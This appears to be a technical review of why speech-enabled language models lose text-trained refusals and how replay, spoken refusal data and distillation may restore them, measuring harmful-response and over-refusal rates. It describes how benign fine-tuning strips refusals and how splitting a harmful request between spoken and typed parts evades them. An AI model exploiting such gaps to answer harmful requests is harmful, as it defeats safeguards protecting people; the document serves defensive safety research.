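# Restoring refusals in speech models with text safety data and spoken refusal examples

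## What is lost when a language model learns to listen, and what to measure first

An audio-language model is a language model that accepts audio, including speech, as input. Developers usually build one by adding components that process sound to an existing text model and continuing to train it on speech. The text model has usually had safety training, so it declines typed requests for help with fraud or a weapon. Some of that behaviour can be lost during the adaptation, and the finished model may answer a spoken request that the original refused when it was typed.

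Developers can try to restore the refusals through training data. They can mix written harmful requests and refusals into the speech training, or have text-to-speech (TTS) software read harmful requests aloud and pair the recordings with refusals. They can also train on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Any of these methods can also make the model refuse harmless requests, so it helps to know how far refusals have fallen, and why, before choosing.

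### Encoder, projector, backbone

Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, describe the usual design as a chain. An encoder, often borrowed from a speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper, turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors. A projector (the survey's term is "modality adapter") shortens that sequence where necessary and maps it into the space in which the language model represents words. The backbone, which is the text-trained language model itself, takes in the projected speech together with any written text and produces the answer one token, or word piece, at a time:

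$$t' = \mathrm{Backbone}\big(\mathrm{Projector}(\mathrm{Encoder}(\text{speech})),\ \mathrm{Embed}(\text{text})\big)$$

The system appends each new token t′ to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

The backbone learned to refuse before it received any audio. Its developers trained it on written requests paired with the responses they wanted, including refusals, and often optimised it further to match human preferences. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal in text models to one direction in the activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Adding that direction made models refuse harmless instructions.

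Refusal of spoken requests seems to depend on much the same mechanism. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, voiced 588 harmful requests with TTS, paired each with a harmless request from the same subject area, and computed the direction that separates the two groups at several points inside five audio-language models. They then deleted the direction at one point at a time and recorded the change in the refusal margin, which measures how strongly the model favours opening its answer with "I'm" or "Sorry" over "Sure" or "Here". In Qwen2.5-Omni, the margin started at 6.85. Deleting the direction at layer 16 of the backbone lowered the margin by 7.10, while deleting it at the projector lowered the margin by 0.013. When they instead deleted a direction computed from written requests alone, still during speech input, the effect was 99%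 as large as the original layer-16 effect.

That effect is overstated. The harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so the direction partly captured phrasing. With naturally worded harmless requests, the layer-16 figure fell to 1.79. The layers still ranked in the same order, and that order supports the view that these models inherit refusal from text.

### What speech instruction tuning changes

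Speech instruction tuning is supervised training on spoken requests paired with the desired responses. Arora and colleagues list transcription, translation, emotion recognition and question answering among the usual tasks, and note that developers often make the data by running TTS over written instruction sets. Developers usually keep the encoder fixed and train the projector from scratch. Some also keep the backbone fixed, while others update it, commonly with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Unless developers add refusals to this data, every example trains the model to answer.

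A speech model can lose refusals in two ways. Updating the backbone can weaken its refusal of both typed and spoken requests. This is catastrophic forgetting, and a common countermeasure is text replay, which mixes text examples like those the backbone was previously trained on into the speech data. Alternatively, the backbone can still refuse typed requests, but spoken requests reach it as vectors unlike those in its safety training and don't trigger a refusal. Freezing the backbone prevents only the forgetting. DeSTA2.5, which has a frozen backbone and also feeds it a transcript of the speech, refused 87% of the harmful spoken requests in Foo and Lee's tests. They had to exclude LLaMA-Omni, another speech model, because it refused almost none of them.

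Published results differ on how much safety degrades from text to speech, so the loss can't be assumed in a particular model. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave leading models the same harmful requests as text and as speech, and found that they refused about equally often in both. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller open models, and their index of safety degradation from text to audio was about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Both studies compared text with speech in a finished model, so neither would detect a loss of refusals that affected both equally.

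### Harmless training data, harmful answers

The most direct evidence of how further speech training affects refusal comes from Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They started with Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, which already accepted speech and mostly refused harmful requests, and fine-tuned each on benign audio, as an ordinary user might. The main training set held 6,083 spoken factual questions from native speakers in 11 English accent regions. They froze the encoders and used LoRA to update the backbones for three to five passes over the data.

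The test used text-to-speech software to convert the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard text benchmark, and the 939 in SafetyBench into audio. A classifier then labelled each answer as harmful or not. The harmful-response rate is the share of answers labelled harmful. Roh and colleagues call this the jailbreak success rate, although the experiment includes no jailbreak attempts.

They also varied which questions they used for training. One method picked them at random. The other ranked every harmless recording by its distance to the nearest harmful one and kept the closest 25, 50 or 75%. Distance was one minus the cosine similarity of the recordings' embeddings (the vectors an encoder assigns to them). Recordings can be close by this measure even if their topics are unrelated. With one encoder, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed was close to a request for instructions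 on hacking a corporate network.

Harmful-response rates on AdvBench, in per cent, before and after training on the spoken questions:

| Model | Before | Random 25% | Closest 25%, by the model's own encoder | Highest in any selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 58.08 | 87.12 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 14.81 | 32.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 30.09 | 37.69 |

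The 87.12% came from Kimi-Audio after training on the quarter of the questions whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful requests. It gave 453 harmful answers out of 520 on AdvBench, up from 24 before training. This result is an extreme, and on SafetyBench the same fine-tuning raised the rate only from 14.16% to 26.30%. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the same training recordings, the AdvBench figure dropped to 0.96%. Random selection also gave erratic results for Kimi-Audio, with 2.88% at half the data and 32.69% at three quarters. For Audio Flamingo 3, selecting questions by their closeness to harmful requests, as measured by its own encoder, made little difference.

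The training material mattered at least as much. Training on multiple-choice questions read aloud raised Kimi-Audio's AdvBench rate to 71.15% but left Qwen2.5-Omni's below 2%. A dataset with written-out reasoning raised the rates of the two models trained on it by less than one point. The experiments show that harmless speech data can remove refusals, sometimes most of them, but they do not establish how large the loss typically is.

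A control experiment by Roh and colleagues matters for any repair that uses text. They fine-tuned two of the models on transcripts of the selected questions instead of the recordings. With the quarter of questions closest in meaning, Audio Flamingo 3 fell to 2.12% after text training and rose to 20.19% after audio training. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the opposite pattern, reaching 16.35% with text and 9.42% with audio. They attribute the difference to the projectors, because Audio Flamingo 3 compresses speech into a region further from text, while Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output through almost unchanged. With only two models, that explanation remains a conjecture, but the result shows that we can't assume text and speech examples have the same effect.

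### Two remedies that need no refusal data

The first remedy reverses the selection and trains on the harmless recordings farthest from harmful ones. This lowered Audio Flamingo 3's harmful-response rate below its starting value in all twelve combinations of distance measure, data share and benchmark. Kimi-Audio improved in five of six combinations when distance was measured by meaning, but its results were less consistent when distance was acoustic. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate still rose in eleven of twelve. Its figures for the farthest quarter by meaning are identical to those for the random quarter on both benchmarks (5.19% and 19.28%), which looks like a copying error and should be checked. Filtering takes little compute, but the strictest setting discards three quarters of the data.

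The second remedy works without changing the model's weights. Roh and colleagues placed a short written instruction before the conversation, telling the model to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests. They tested it on one badly affected version of each model, but not on the version that had reached 87.12%. On AdvBench, the rate of harmful answers fell from 65.58% to zero for Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to zero for Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.09% to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On SafetyBench, between 0.43% and 5.92% of answers were still harmful.

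A system prompt this effective is the obvious first thing to try, and any training-based repair should have to beat it. But Roh and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests under either remedy, and a model that refused every request would also score zero.

### Whether recognition survives

Roh and colleagues interpret the damage as the model still detecting harmful content but no longer refusing it. For each of two models, they computed a refusal direction before fine-tuning, defined as the average activation on AdvBench requests the model refused minus the average on those it answered. They then measured how strongly the fine-tuned versions still expressed that direction. In Audio Flamingo 3, at layer 26, the value fell from about 186 to about 34 after audio training on the quarter of the data closest in meaning, and to about 8 with three quarters of the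 data. The frozen encoder still produced the same representation of the sound. General ability held up, with accuracy on a set of spoken reasoning tasks changing by −5.3, −4.0 and +0.7 points across the three models.

These results show that refusal weakens in a model that otherwise works. They are weaker evidence that the backbone still distinguishes harmful speech from harmless speech, because the analysis tracked the refusal signal and did not measure harm recognition separately. The Qwen2.5-Omni direction also depends on a single answered request, the only one of 520 that the original model failed to refuse. The recovery under the system prompt is probably the best sign that the backbone still recognizes harm, but the prompt was not tested on harmless requests.

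If recognition survives, training may only need to reconnect it to refusal. A modest number of examples could then be enough, and refusals learned on some kinds of harm should extend to others. This is an inference that Roh and colleagues did not test. Several results would count against it. The system prompt might make a damaged model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones as often as it refuses the harmful ones. Training on spoken fraud requests might restore refusals only for fraud. Or a simple classifier fitted to the original model's activations might fail to separate harmful from harmless speech when applied to the adapted model's.

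If such a classifier succeeded, we would learn less than if it failed, because a model can contain information that doesn't influence what it writes. Foo and Lee could separate their harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, yet deleting the direction there changed the refusal margin by only about 0.1.

### The measurement to take before any repair

The baseline needs a fixed set of harmful requests and a fixed set of harmless ones, each in three forms: text only, audio only, and audio with a written prompt. The written prompt should be neutral, such as "Answer the question in the recording," because many deployed systems include one. The adapted model receives all three forms, and the original backbone, if its developers have released it, receives only the text.

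If the adapted model refuses less often than the backbone on the same text, that suggests forgetting. If it refuses in text but complies in audio, the refusal is not carrying over to speech. The difference between results for audio alone and audio with the neutral prompt shows how much written context affects the result. Repeating the run with a safety prompt, on harmless as well as harmful requests, fills the gap that Roh and colleagues left. Mishearing can produce any of these patterns, so Aloufi and colleagues scored safety only on answers that showed the model had understood the request. The number of answers excluded this way is worth reporting.

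Two rates summarise each condition:

$$\text{harmful-response rate}=\frac{\text{harmful requests that receive a harmful response}}{\text{all harmful requests}}$$

$$\text{over-refusal rate}=\frac{\text{harmless requests that the model refuses}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

The over-refusal rate follows the definition that *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) applies to audio models, and it depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. *AOR-Bench* uses requests that sound harmful until the background noise is taken into account, and 12 models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of them. General trivia would give far lower rates. A useful test set therefore includes benign counterparts, which are harmless requests that differ from harmful ones by only a few words.

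A model can give a harmless answer to a harmful request without refusing it, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the harmful-response rate. In Aloufi and colleagues' audio tests, Phi-4-Multimodal refused about 50% of harmful requests and gave harmful or risky answers to about 10%. Most of the rest were harmless answers, such as general information or discouragement.

Judges handle these middle cases differently. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal score by keyword matching, which counts any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. This method misses refusals in unusual words and counts an apology followed by instructions as a refusal, so they added a classifier that scores harmfulness separately. However, a harm classifier labels a garbled or off-topic answer as safe even though the model refused nothing. In their open-ended tasks, Wang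 and colleagues label broken or irrelevant output separately, which avoids crediting a speech model for failing to understand.

A language model acting as judge can apply finer categories, but these leave more room for disagreement. Aloufi and colleagues had their judge label each response as refusal, harmless, risky or harmful, and counted warnings followed by usable detail as unsafe. The judge's labels matched those of a human annotator, one of the paper's authors, only 68% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be between refusal and harmless, which would not affect the harmful-response rate, but the overall figure does not show how many.

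Metrics that score only the opening of an answer are likely to be least accurate on a half-repaired model. For Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee found that the sign of their first-token margin agreed with judges' labels 97% of the time where the margin was large. Agreement was 70% on answers produced after they had deleted the refusal direction, where most margins were near zero. The same judge should therefore score complete answers before and after a repair, and a person should read a sample from each condition.

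## Mixing text safety data back into the speech training

Text replay directly targets forgetting in the backbone, because the model keeps training on refusals of typed requests while it learns speech. It is much less certain that this also restores refusals of spoken requests.

### The procedure and its loss

Developers first choose the text examples, each a typed request with the response the model should give. Some of the requests should be harmless and have ordinary answers, because a text set made only of refusals would teach the model to refuse whatever it reads. They then fix r, the share of training examples that comes from this set, and fill each batch accordingly. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

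$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(a,y)\sim D_{\text{speech}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid a)\right]}_{\text{speech loss}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{text}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{text safety loss}}$$

Here θ stands for the trainable weights, a for a recording together with any written prompt, x for a typed request and y for the desired response. The model's probability for a response, p_θ, is the product of its token probabilities, and each loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the desired responses. The losses include only response tokens because training should teach the model to answer requests rather than write them. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the text loss relative to the speech loss.

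When speech and text examples are mixed in one batch, r determines λ. The average loss of the batch is (1 − r) times the speech loss plus r times the text loss. Dividing by 1 − r gives the speech loss plus λ times the text loss, where λ = r/(1 − r). *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses this form for text models. With 10% text, λ is 1/9. Developers can also draw separate speech and text batches and set λ freely, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does in most of its experiments.

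The conversion assumes that every example carries equal weight. Many training programs average over tokens instead, so a short refusal counts for less than a longer example. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter text model adapted to Welsh and to command-line work. The model's three replay sets made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the listed tokens. Anyone reporting a share of safety data should therefore say whether it is a share of examples or of tokens.

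### Three sources of replay text

The obvious replay data are the examples that taught the backbone to refuse, but developers rarely publish them. The alternatives are public safety datasets and responses generated by the unmodified backbone. Fang and colleagues compared all three sources in text models. They fine-tuned four models on five ordinary tasks, including school mathematics and medical questions, with safety data making up 10% of the examples. They then used a classifier to evaluate the models' responses to requests from four safety test sets. Only OLMo2 could be tested with all three sources, because the other models don't come with their original training data.

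Harmful-response rates after fine-tuning, in per cent, averaged over the five tasks:

| Safety data mixed in | OLMo2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| Original post-training data | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| Public: Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| Public: BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Self-generated, with unsafe responses corrected | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

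Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse than adding no safety data. Poor responses in the dataset are a likely reason, since supervised training teaches a model to copy whatever responses it is given. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, found this problem in another public dataset, SafeRLHF, where many of the responses marked as preferred were still harmful. They had Llama 2 write new responses before training.

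Public data can also work well. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), mixing 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses into Llama 2's mathematics training cut harmful-response rates to nearly zero on two benchmarks of similar requests. But *DataRx* (2026) found that randomly mixing public safety sets into the fine-tuning of text models gave highly inconsistent results. A dataset's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help, and a developer should at least run a harm classifier over its responses before using it.

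To create the self-generated data, Fang and colleagues prompted each model to write safety-related requests and then answer them. They removed noisy, repeated and irrelevant requests, used a guardrail model to flag unsafe answers, and kept corrected versions of those answers. When there were enough corrected answers, they made up half of the safety data, although the unsafe answers were less than 10% of what the model had generated.

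Most of Llama 3's improvement came from correcting its unsafe responses. Mixing in its own uncorrected responses gave a harmful-response rate of 5.91%, barely below the 6.28% without any safety data. Dropping the unsafe responses lowered the rate to 4.99%, and correcting them lowered it to 0.58%. OLMo2 was already at 0.55% with uncorrected responses and reached 0.50% with corrected ones. Replaying a model's own responses seems to be enough when the model already refuses reliably, but otherwise it also preserves the model's failures to refuse.

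Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a point, but Mistral lost about nine points on a pronoun-resolution test and four on medical questions. Fang and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, which matters because half of the safety data could be corrected borderline cases.

Drayson's replay data for Jupiter-N included part of the backbone's original post-training data and new responses from the unmodified backbone, mostly to chat and instruction prompts. On AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for AI agents, the harm measure fell from 78.6% to 73.4% with the model's reasoning mode off and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it on. Drayson didn't train a full-size version without replay, so these results don't show that replay caused the improvement. In trials on a 4-billion-parameter model, adding self-generated replay raised instruction-following accuracy from 86.1% to 88.2%, close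 to the original 88.7%. Mathematics accuracy, which had fallen from 85.8% to 81.7%, didn't recover. Drayson also changed other training settings between these trials, so the results are only suggestive.

### Why a model's own responses limit change

Self-generated replay has a property that other text lacks: ordinary next-token training on it penalises departure from the old model. Write π for the unmodified backbone and p_θ for the model in training. For a typed request x, sample a response y from π and compute the usual loss, −log p_θ(y | x). Averaged over many samples, and with log π(y | x) added and subtracted, this becomes

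$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]
&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]\\
&=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)+H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from the old one's. The second is the entropy of the old model's responses, which training can't change because it doesn't depend on θ. Minimising the loss on sampled responses is therefore the same, on average, as minimising the divergence. Marek and colleagues give this argument for whole texts, but it also holds for each request separately.

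The divergence is largest where the new model gives low probability to something the old model often wrote. For example, it is large if the old model nearly always refused a request and the new model rarely does. At the start of speech training the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero and the text loss has zero gradient on average. The average gradient becomes nonzero only as the new model drifts from the old one.

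The equality holds only if the responses are sampled from the backbone's own distribution and kept without selection. It fails for corrected responses, like those that helped Llama 3, because the target is then a better-behaved model than the original.

Developers can also compute the divergence directly by running a frozen copy of the backbone and comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. This takes extra computation but gives a less noisy signal than using one sampled token at a time. Marek and colleagues tried both methods when they fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and measured forgetting with science and general-knowledge tests. The direct penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it was computed on the model's own text or on text from another model's training corpus. Next-token training on the other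 model's corpus caused more forgetting than no replay. This fits the derivation, since that text came from a different distribution and the model had to learn it as new material.

Marek and colleagues also found that, in a 205-million-parameter model, LoRA learned less of the new material than full fine-tuning and forgot more of the old, so using LoRA doesn't guarantee that earlier behaviour survives. Their models of about 6 million parameters, when trained close to capacity, couldn't learn new text without losing old text, even with strong replay. It isn't clear how close the backbones of current speech models come to that limit.

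Their method of generating replay data must change to protect refusals. They gave Llama only the marker that opens a text and let it continue, which produced text such as trial reports, fairy tales and program code. Little of this text is likely to contain refusals. For safety replay, the backbone has to generate responses to harmful requests, and to harmless ones that it should keep answering.

### Replay inside speech training

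In *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested replay while a text model was learning speech. They took an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, removed its vision encoder and added 10,000 speech tokens to its vocabulary so that it could take in and produce speech. In three training stages, the model learned to transcribe recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of 960 hours of read English, then to read the same sentences aloud, and finally to answer spoken questions. They used LoRA on the attention layers but fully retrained the embeddings, the output layers and the last five attention layers.

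They compared three countermeasures. Model merging averages the final weights with those of the original model and the earlier stages. Another method lowers α, the factor that scales the LoRA update when the model runs:

$$y = Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r_{\text{LoRA}}}BAx$$

W is the original weight matrix, A and B are the small trained matrices and r_LoRA is their rank. A lower α moves the result back towards the original layer. Experience replay, the third method, adds random examples from every earlier dataset to each new stage. Each earlier dataset contributed examples equal to 0.5% of the size of the new one, so the replayed examples totalled 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% over the three stages. Llama's original training data aren't public, so the replay used Magpie-Air, instruction data generated by a related Llama model, instead.

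Accuracy after all three stages, in per cent:

| Training | Typed questions, LLaMA-Questions | Typed questions, Trivia | Instruction following, typed | Spoken questions, text answers, LLaMA-Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 70.0 | 78.9 | 67.1 | – |
| No countermeasure | 14.3 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Linear merging | 19.3 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| α lowered from 16 to 14 | 16.0 | 0.3 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
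| Replay | 66.3 | 66.4 | 47.5 | 50.3 |
| Replay and linear merging | 68.0 | 68.8 | 50.3 | 44.7 |
| Replay and α = 14 | 68.7 | 66.5 | 49.0 | 50.7 |

Replay recovered most of the lost knowledge and about two thirds of the lost instruction following. It improved answers to spoken questions far more than the other methods did. TIES and DARE, which are more elaborate merging methods, did no better than linear merging on typed questions. Adding linear merging to replay slightly improved answers to typed questions but lowered accuracy on spoken ones.

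The alternatives were tested only at mild settings. Lowering α from 16 to 14 weakens the LoRA update by only an eighth and doesn't affect the fully retrained layers. The merged models took 90% of their weight from the final stage. Stronger settings might have kept more of the text ability but made speech performance somewhat worse.

Hsiao and colleagues measured question answering and instruction following, but not safety. Their instruction-following test, IFEval, checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a length limit. Declining a harmful request is a separate behaviour, and general instruction data may contain few examples of it. The size of the loss may also differ for a model that only listens, because it would skip the stage that teaches speech production, where most of the forgetting occurred. The replay text and the questions for the final stage's new speech data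 both came from Magpie-Air.

### Whether typed refusals reach spoken requests

Text replay can train only the backbone of an audio-language model, because a typed request enters the backbone as word embeddings and bypasses the encoder and the projector. If the backbone is frozen, replay has no effect. If the backbone is trainable but still refuses typed requests, the text loss is already low and gives little correction, even when the model complies with the same requests spoken aloud. Replay can prevent forgetting in the backbone, but any benefit for speech has to come through the processing that the backbone shares between text and speech.

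There is some evidence that the model handles spoken and typed requests alike. Foo and Lee deleted a direction computed from spoken requests while Qwen2.5-Omni was reading typed ones, and this had 73% of the effect of deleting the direction computed from text. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 would mean they were the same. On 47 reworded spoken requests, deleting the direction kept 75% of its effect, so shared wording can't account for all of the overlap. But all the speech was synthetic, and the model may have been working from something like an internal transcript. Foo and Lee also didn't train anything, so the shared direction makes it plausible that training in text would transfer to speech, but doesn't show that it would.

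Whether refusals learned from text carry over to speech may also depend on the projector. They should carry over more readily in Qwen2.5-Omni than in Audio Flamingo 3 if, as Roh and colleagues argue, speech lies closer to text in Qwen2.5-Omni. Their experiments did not include training on refusals, so this prediction still needs a test.

### Text-only alignment and synthetic audio in Qwen2-Audio

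Lu and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They further trained Qwen2-Audio, which already accepted speech, on 3,000 typed requests from SafeRLHF, 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless. One version used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce a given response. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response over a rejected one, relative to a fixed reference model. This safety training came after the speech training and included no speech tasks, but it does show how typed safety examples affect the model's responses to spoken requests.

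Their own method, SEA, supplies audio input without recording or synthesising any sound. GPT-4o-mini picks out the harmful phrase in a typed request and replaces it with "this activity" or "this product". If the phrase describes an activity, GPT-4o-mini also expands it into a full sentence, such as one saying that a man is laundering money. SEA then tries to find an encoder output that the model processes as if it were a recording of that content.

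The search starts from silence. The encoder processes a silent clip, and the resulting embedding E becomes the only thing that training can change, while every weight in the model stays fixed. The model receives E with two questions, one about what the audio contains and one about the speaker. The desired answers are the harmful content and a description drawn from a short list, for example a woman speaking English in a neutral mood. Gradient descent adjusts E to make both answers likely:

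$$E^{*}=\arg\min_{E}\;-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\log p\big(y_k\mid x_k,\mathrm{Projector}(E)\big)$$

Here, x₁ and x₂ are the two questions, and y₁ and y₂ are the desired answers. The search runs for at most 100 epochs and stops early once the model's answers match the desired ones closely enough. For Qwen2-Audio, it took about 12 seconds per example on one consumer graphics card and succeeded for 98.4% of the 3,000 examples. When Lu and colleagues reworded the question about content, the model still reported the intended content 97.2% of the time. They then trained the model on the optimised embedding, the typed request with its harmful phrase removed, and the original safe response.

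The test requests came in four forms: fully typed, fully spoken by TTS, and two in which TTS read only the harmful phrase, with or without three seconds of white noise before it. In those last two, the model also received a typed instruction to give steps for carrying out the activity named in the audio. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, and its last column gives a speech-understanding score from AIR-Bench, where higher is better.

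| Qwen2-Audio | Fully typed | Fully spoken | Phrase spoken | Phrase spoken after noise | AIR-Bench speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.66 | 7.70 | 24.06 | 34.31 | 5.47 |
| Text SFT | 5.05 | 4.82 | 21.40 | 16.45 | 5.58 |
| Text DPO | 6.58 | 4.85 | 18.87 | 35.56 | 5.58 |
| SEA with SFT | 3.31 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 1.77 | 4.87 |
| SEA with DPO | 7.71 | 4.61 | 3.16 | 4.15 | 5.57 |

Two of the starting values are in doubt because the paper's breakdown by type of harm lists 34.31% for the plain spoken phrase and 24.06% for the version with noise, the reverse of its main results. Averaging the two forms avoids this problem and gives a starting rate of 29.2%. Text SFT lowers that average to 18.9% and text DPO to 27.2%, while SEA lowers it to 1.8% with SFT and 3.7% with DPO.

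On fully spoken requests, both text-only methods cut the rate by about 37%, compared with 66% and 55% on typed requests. SEA with DPO did barely better than text DPO. Only SEA with SFT lowered the rate clearly further, but it also reduced the AIR-Bench speech score by 0.6 points and the sound and music scores by less. The text-only methods didn't lower any of these scores.

SEA's large advantage is on requests split between audio and text. Its training examples have the same form, with a harmful phrase in the audio and a harmless-looking written instruction, while the text-only models never saw a request built that way. Since the test phrases came from TTS, the result shows that optimised embeddings can stand in for real audio. It is weaker evidence that text-only training fails on speech itself. A comparison with a model trained on synthesised speech is still missing, even though TTS can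 produce real audio for the same phrases.

Qwen2-Audio was also an easy case, because it gave harmful responses to fewer spoken requests than typed ones even before training. Aloufi and colleagues likewise found its responses slightly more toxic for text than for audio, although their separate index showed safety getting worse in audio. Lu and colleagues measured the opposite pattern in an older model, Qwen-Audio, which gave harmful responses to 12.20% of typed requests and 47.24% of spoken ones. Repairing that model would have been a much harder test of whether safety training transfers from text to speech, but they trained only Qwen2-Audio. They also didn't measure over-refusal.

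### Why speech may differ from pictures

Research on vision models gives a reason to doubt that text alignment is enough. Lu and colleagues cite Hu and others (2024), who found that it helps only when the typed part of the request is explicitly harmful. For example, if a user shows a picture of a bomb and asks how to use the product to rob a bank, the text alone gives the model grounds to refuse. But if the user asks how to make the product, the harm is visible only in the image, and text-aligned models tend to comply.

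Text safety data should help more with speech than with images. A recording of a harmful request contains the same words as the typed version, and speech training often includes transcription, which teaches the model to link the two. A picture of a bomb contains no words, so the model has to work out what it shows and why that matters. The drop on fully spoken requests in Qwen2-Audio fits this view.

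The nearest visual equivalent of speech is a picture of written words. Lu and colleagues tested such pictures on the vision model LLaVA-1.5, printing the harmful phrase in the image and pairing it with a harmless-looking typed instruction. Text SFT lowered the harmful-response rate from 27.32% to 2.31%, while text DPO lowered it only to 17.21%. Printed words can't fully explain the improvement, because text SFT also lowered the rate from 30.20% to 5.57% for generated pictures of the harmful subject with no printed phrase. When the image contained both the picture and the phrase, the rate fell from 62.78% but was still 37.69%.

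Alternatively, the failures may come from splitting the request, whether it is typed or spoken. In the harder audio tests, the harmful phrase and the instruction to act on it arrive separately, and the model has to combine them before it can recognize a harmful request. A typed control, with the same phrase in a quoted passage followed by the same instruction, would help separate the two explanations. If text-trained models failed that too, the cause would be the split. If they refused the typed version but complied when the phrase was spoken, the weakness would be in the transfer from text to audio.

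### Carrying the backbone's answers over to speech

Several recent methods use the text backbone in another way, as a teacher for spoken input. In *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026), a frozen copy of the original backbone reads the correct text while the model in training receives the speech. An added loss pulls the second model's next-token probabilities towards the first's:

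$$L_{\text{distil}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi(\cdot\mid \text{text context}_{<t})\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid \text{speech and text context}_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

T is the number of text tokens. Unlike the text safety loss, this loss depends on how the model responds to speech, so it can correct a difference between typed and spoken input. The training addresses forgetting separately, with text-only batches. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) also measures the two problems separately, and trains with a similar mixture of ordinary and distillation losses. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) combines distillation from typed and from spoken questions. In tests of dialogue and audio question answering, it reports better results on both kinds of question than without distillation.

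None of these results shows that refusals transfer, but the same loss could transfer them. If the training speech included harmful requests, the teacher would refuse each one based on its transcript, and the loss would train the speech model to match that refusal when given the audio. The developer would not have to write refusals by hand, but would need spoken harmful requests and a backbone that still refuses reliably in text.

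## Building spoken harmful requests paired with refusals

Training on spoken refusal examples requires recordings of harmful requests, but few ready-made collections exist. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, found no alignment dataset designed for audio-language models, so they converted a written one to speech with text-to-speech software. Written safety datasets are already sorted by type of harm, and many include safe responses. But a request can lose its harmful meaning when it is reworded or the synthesiser garbles it, and training on the paired refusal then teaches the model to refuse something harmless.

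### Selecting requests by category

Yang, Qu and colleagues drew 50 harmful requests from each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, 700 in total. Equal quotas prevent the largest categories from dominating. The standard benchmarks are uneven. When Foo and Lee merged three of them, 498 of the resulting 588 requests came from AdvBench and only four were about drugs.

Models also refuse some kinds of harm more reliably than others. In the audio tests of *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsafe answers much less often than its average when the harm was physical, and more often when it involved privacy or psychological harm. Aloufi and colleagues found relatively high refusal rates for privacy violations, drug abuse and financial crime in the two models they tested. These results don't conflict, because the models and requests differ, but they mean that a developer can't assume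 a new model will be weak in the same categories as another. Breaking the baseline measurement down by category shows which categories need more than an equal share of the examples.

Near-duplicates waste the quota. Foo and Lee removed them by comparing the sets of tokens, A and B, in each pair of requests within a category:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

They treated two requests with a similarity of 0.8 or more as duplicates. Counting whole words, "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I pick a door lock?" share six of seven distinct words, which gives 0.86, so one of them would be removed.

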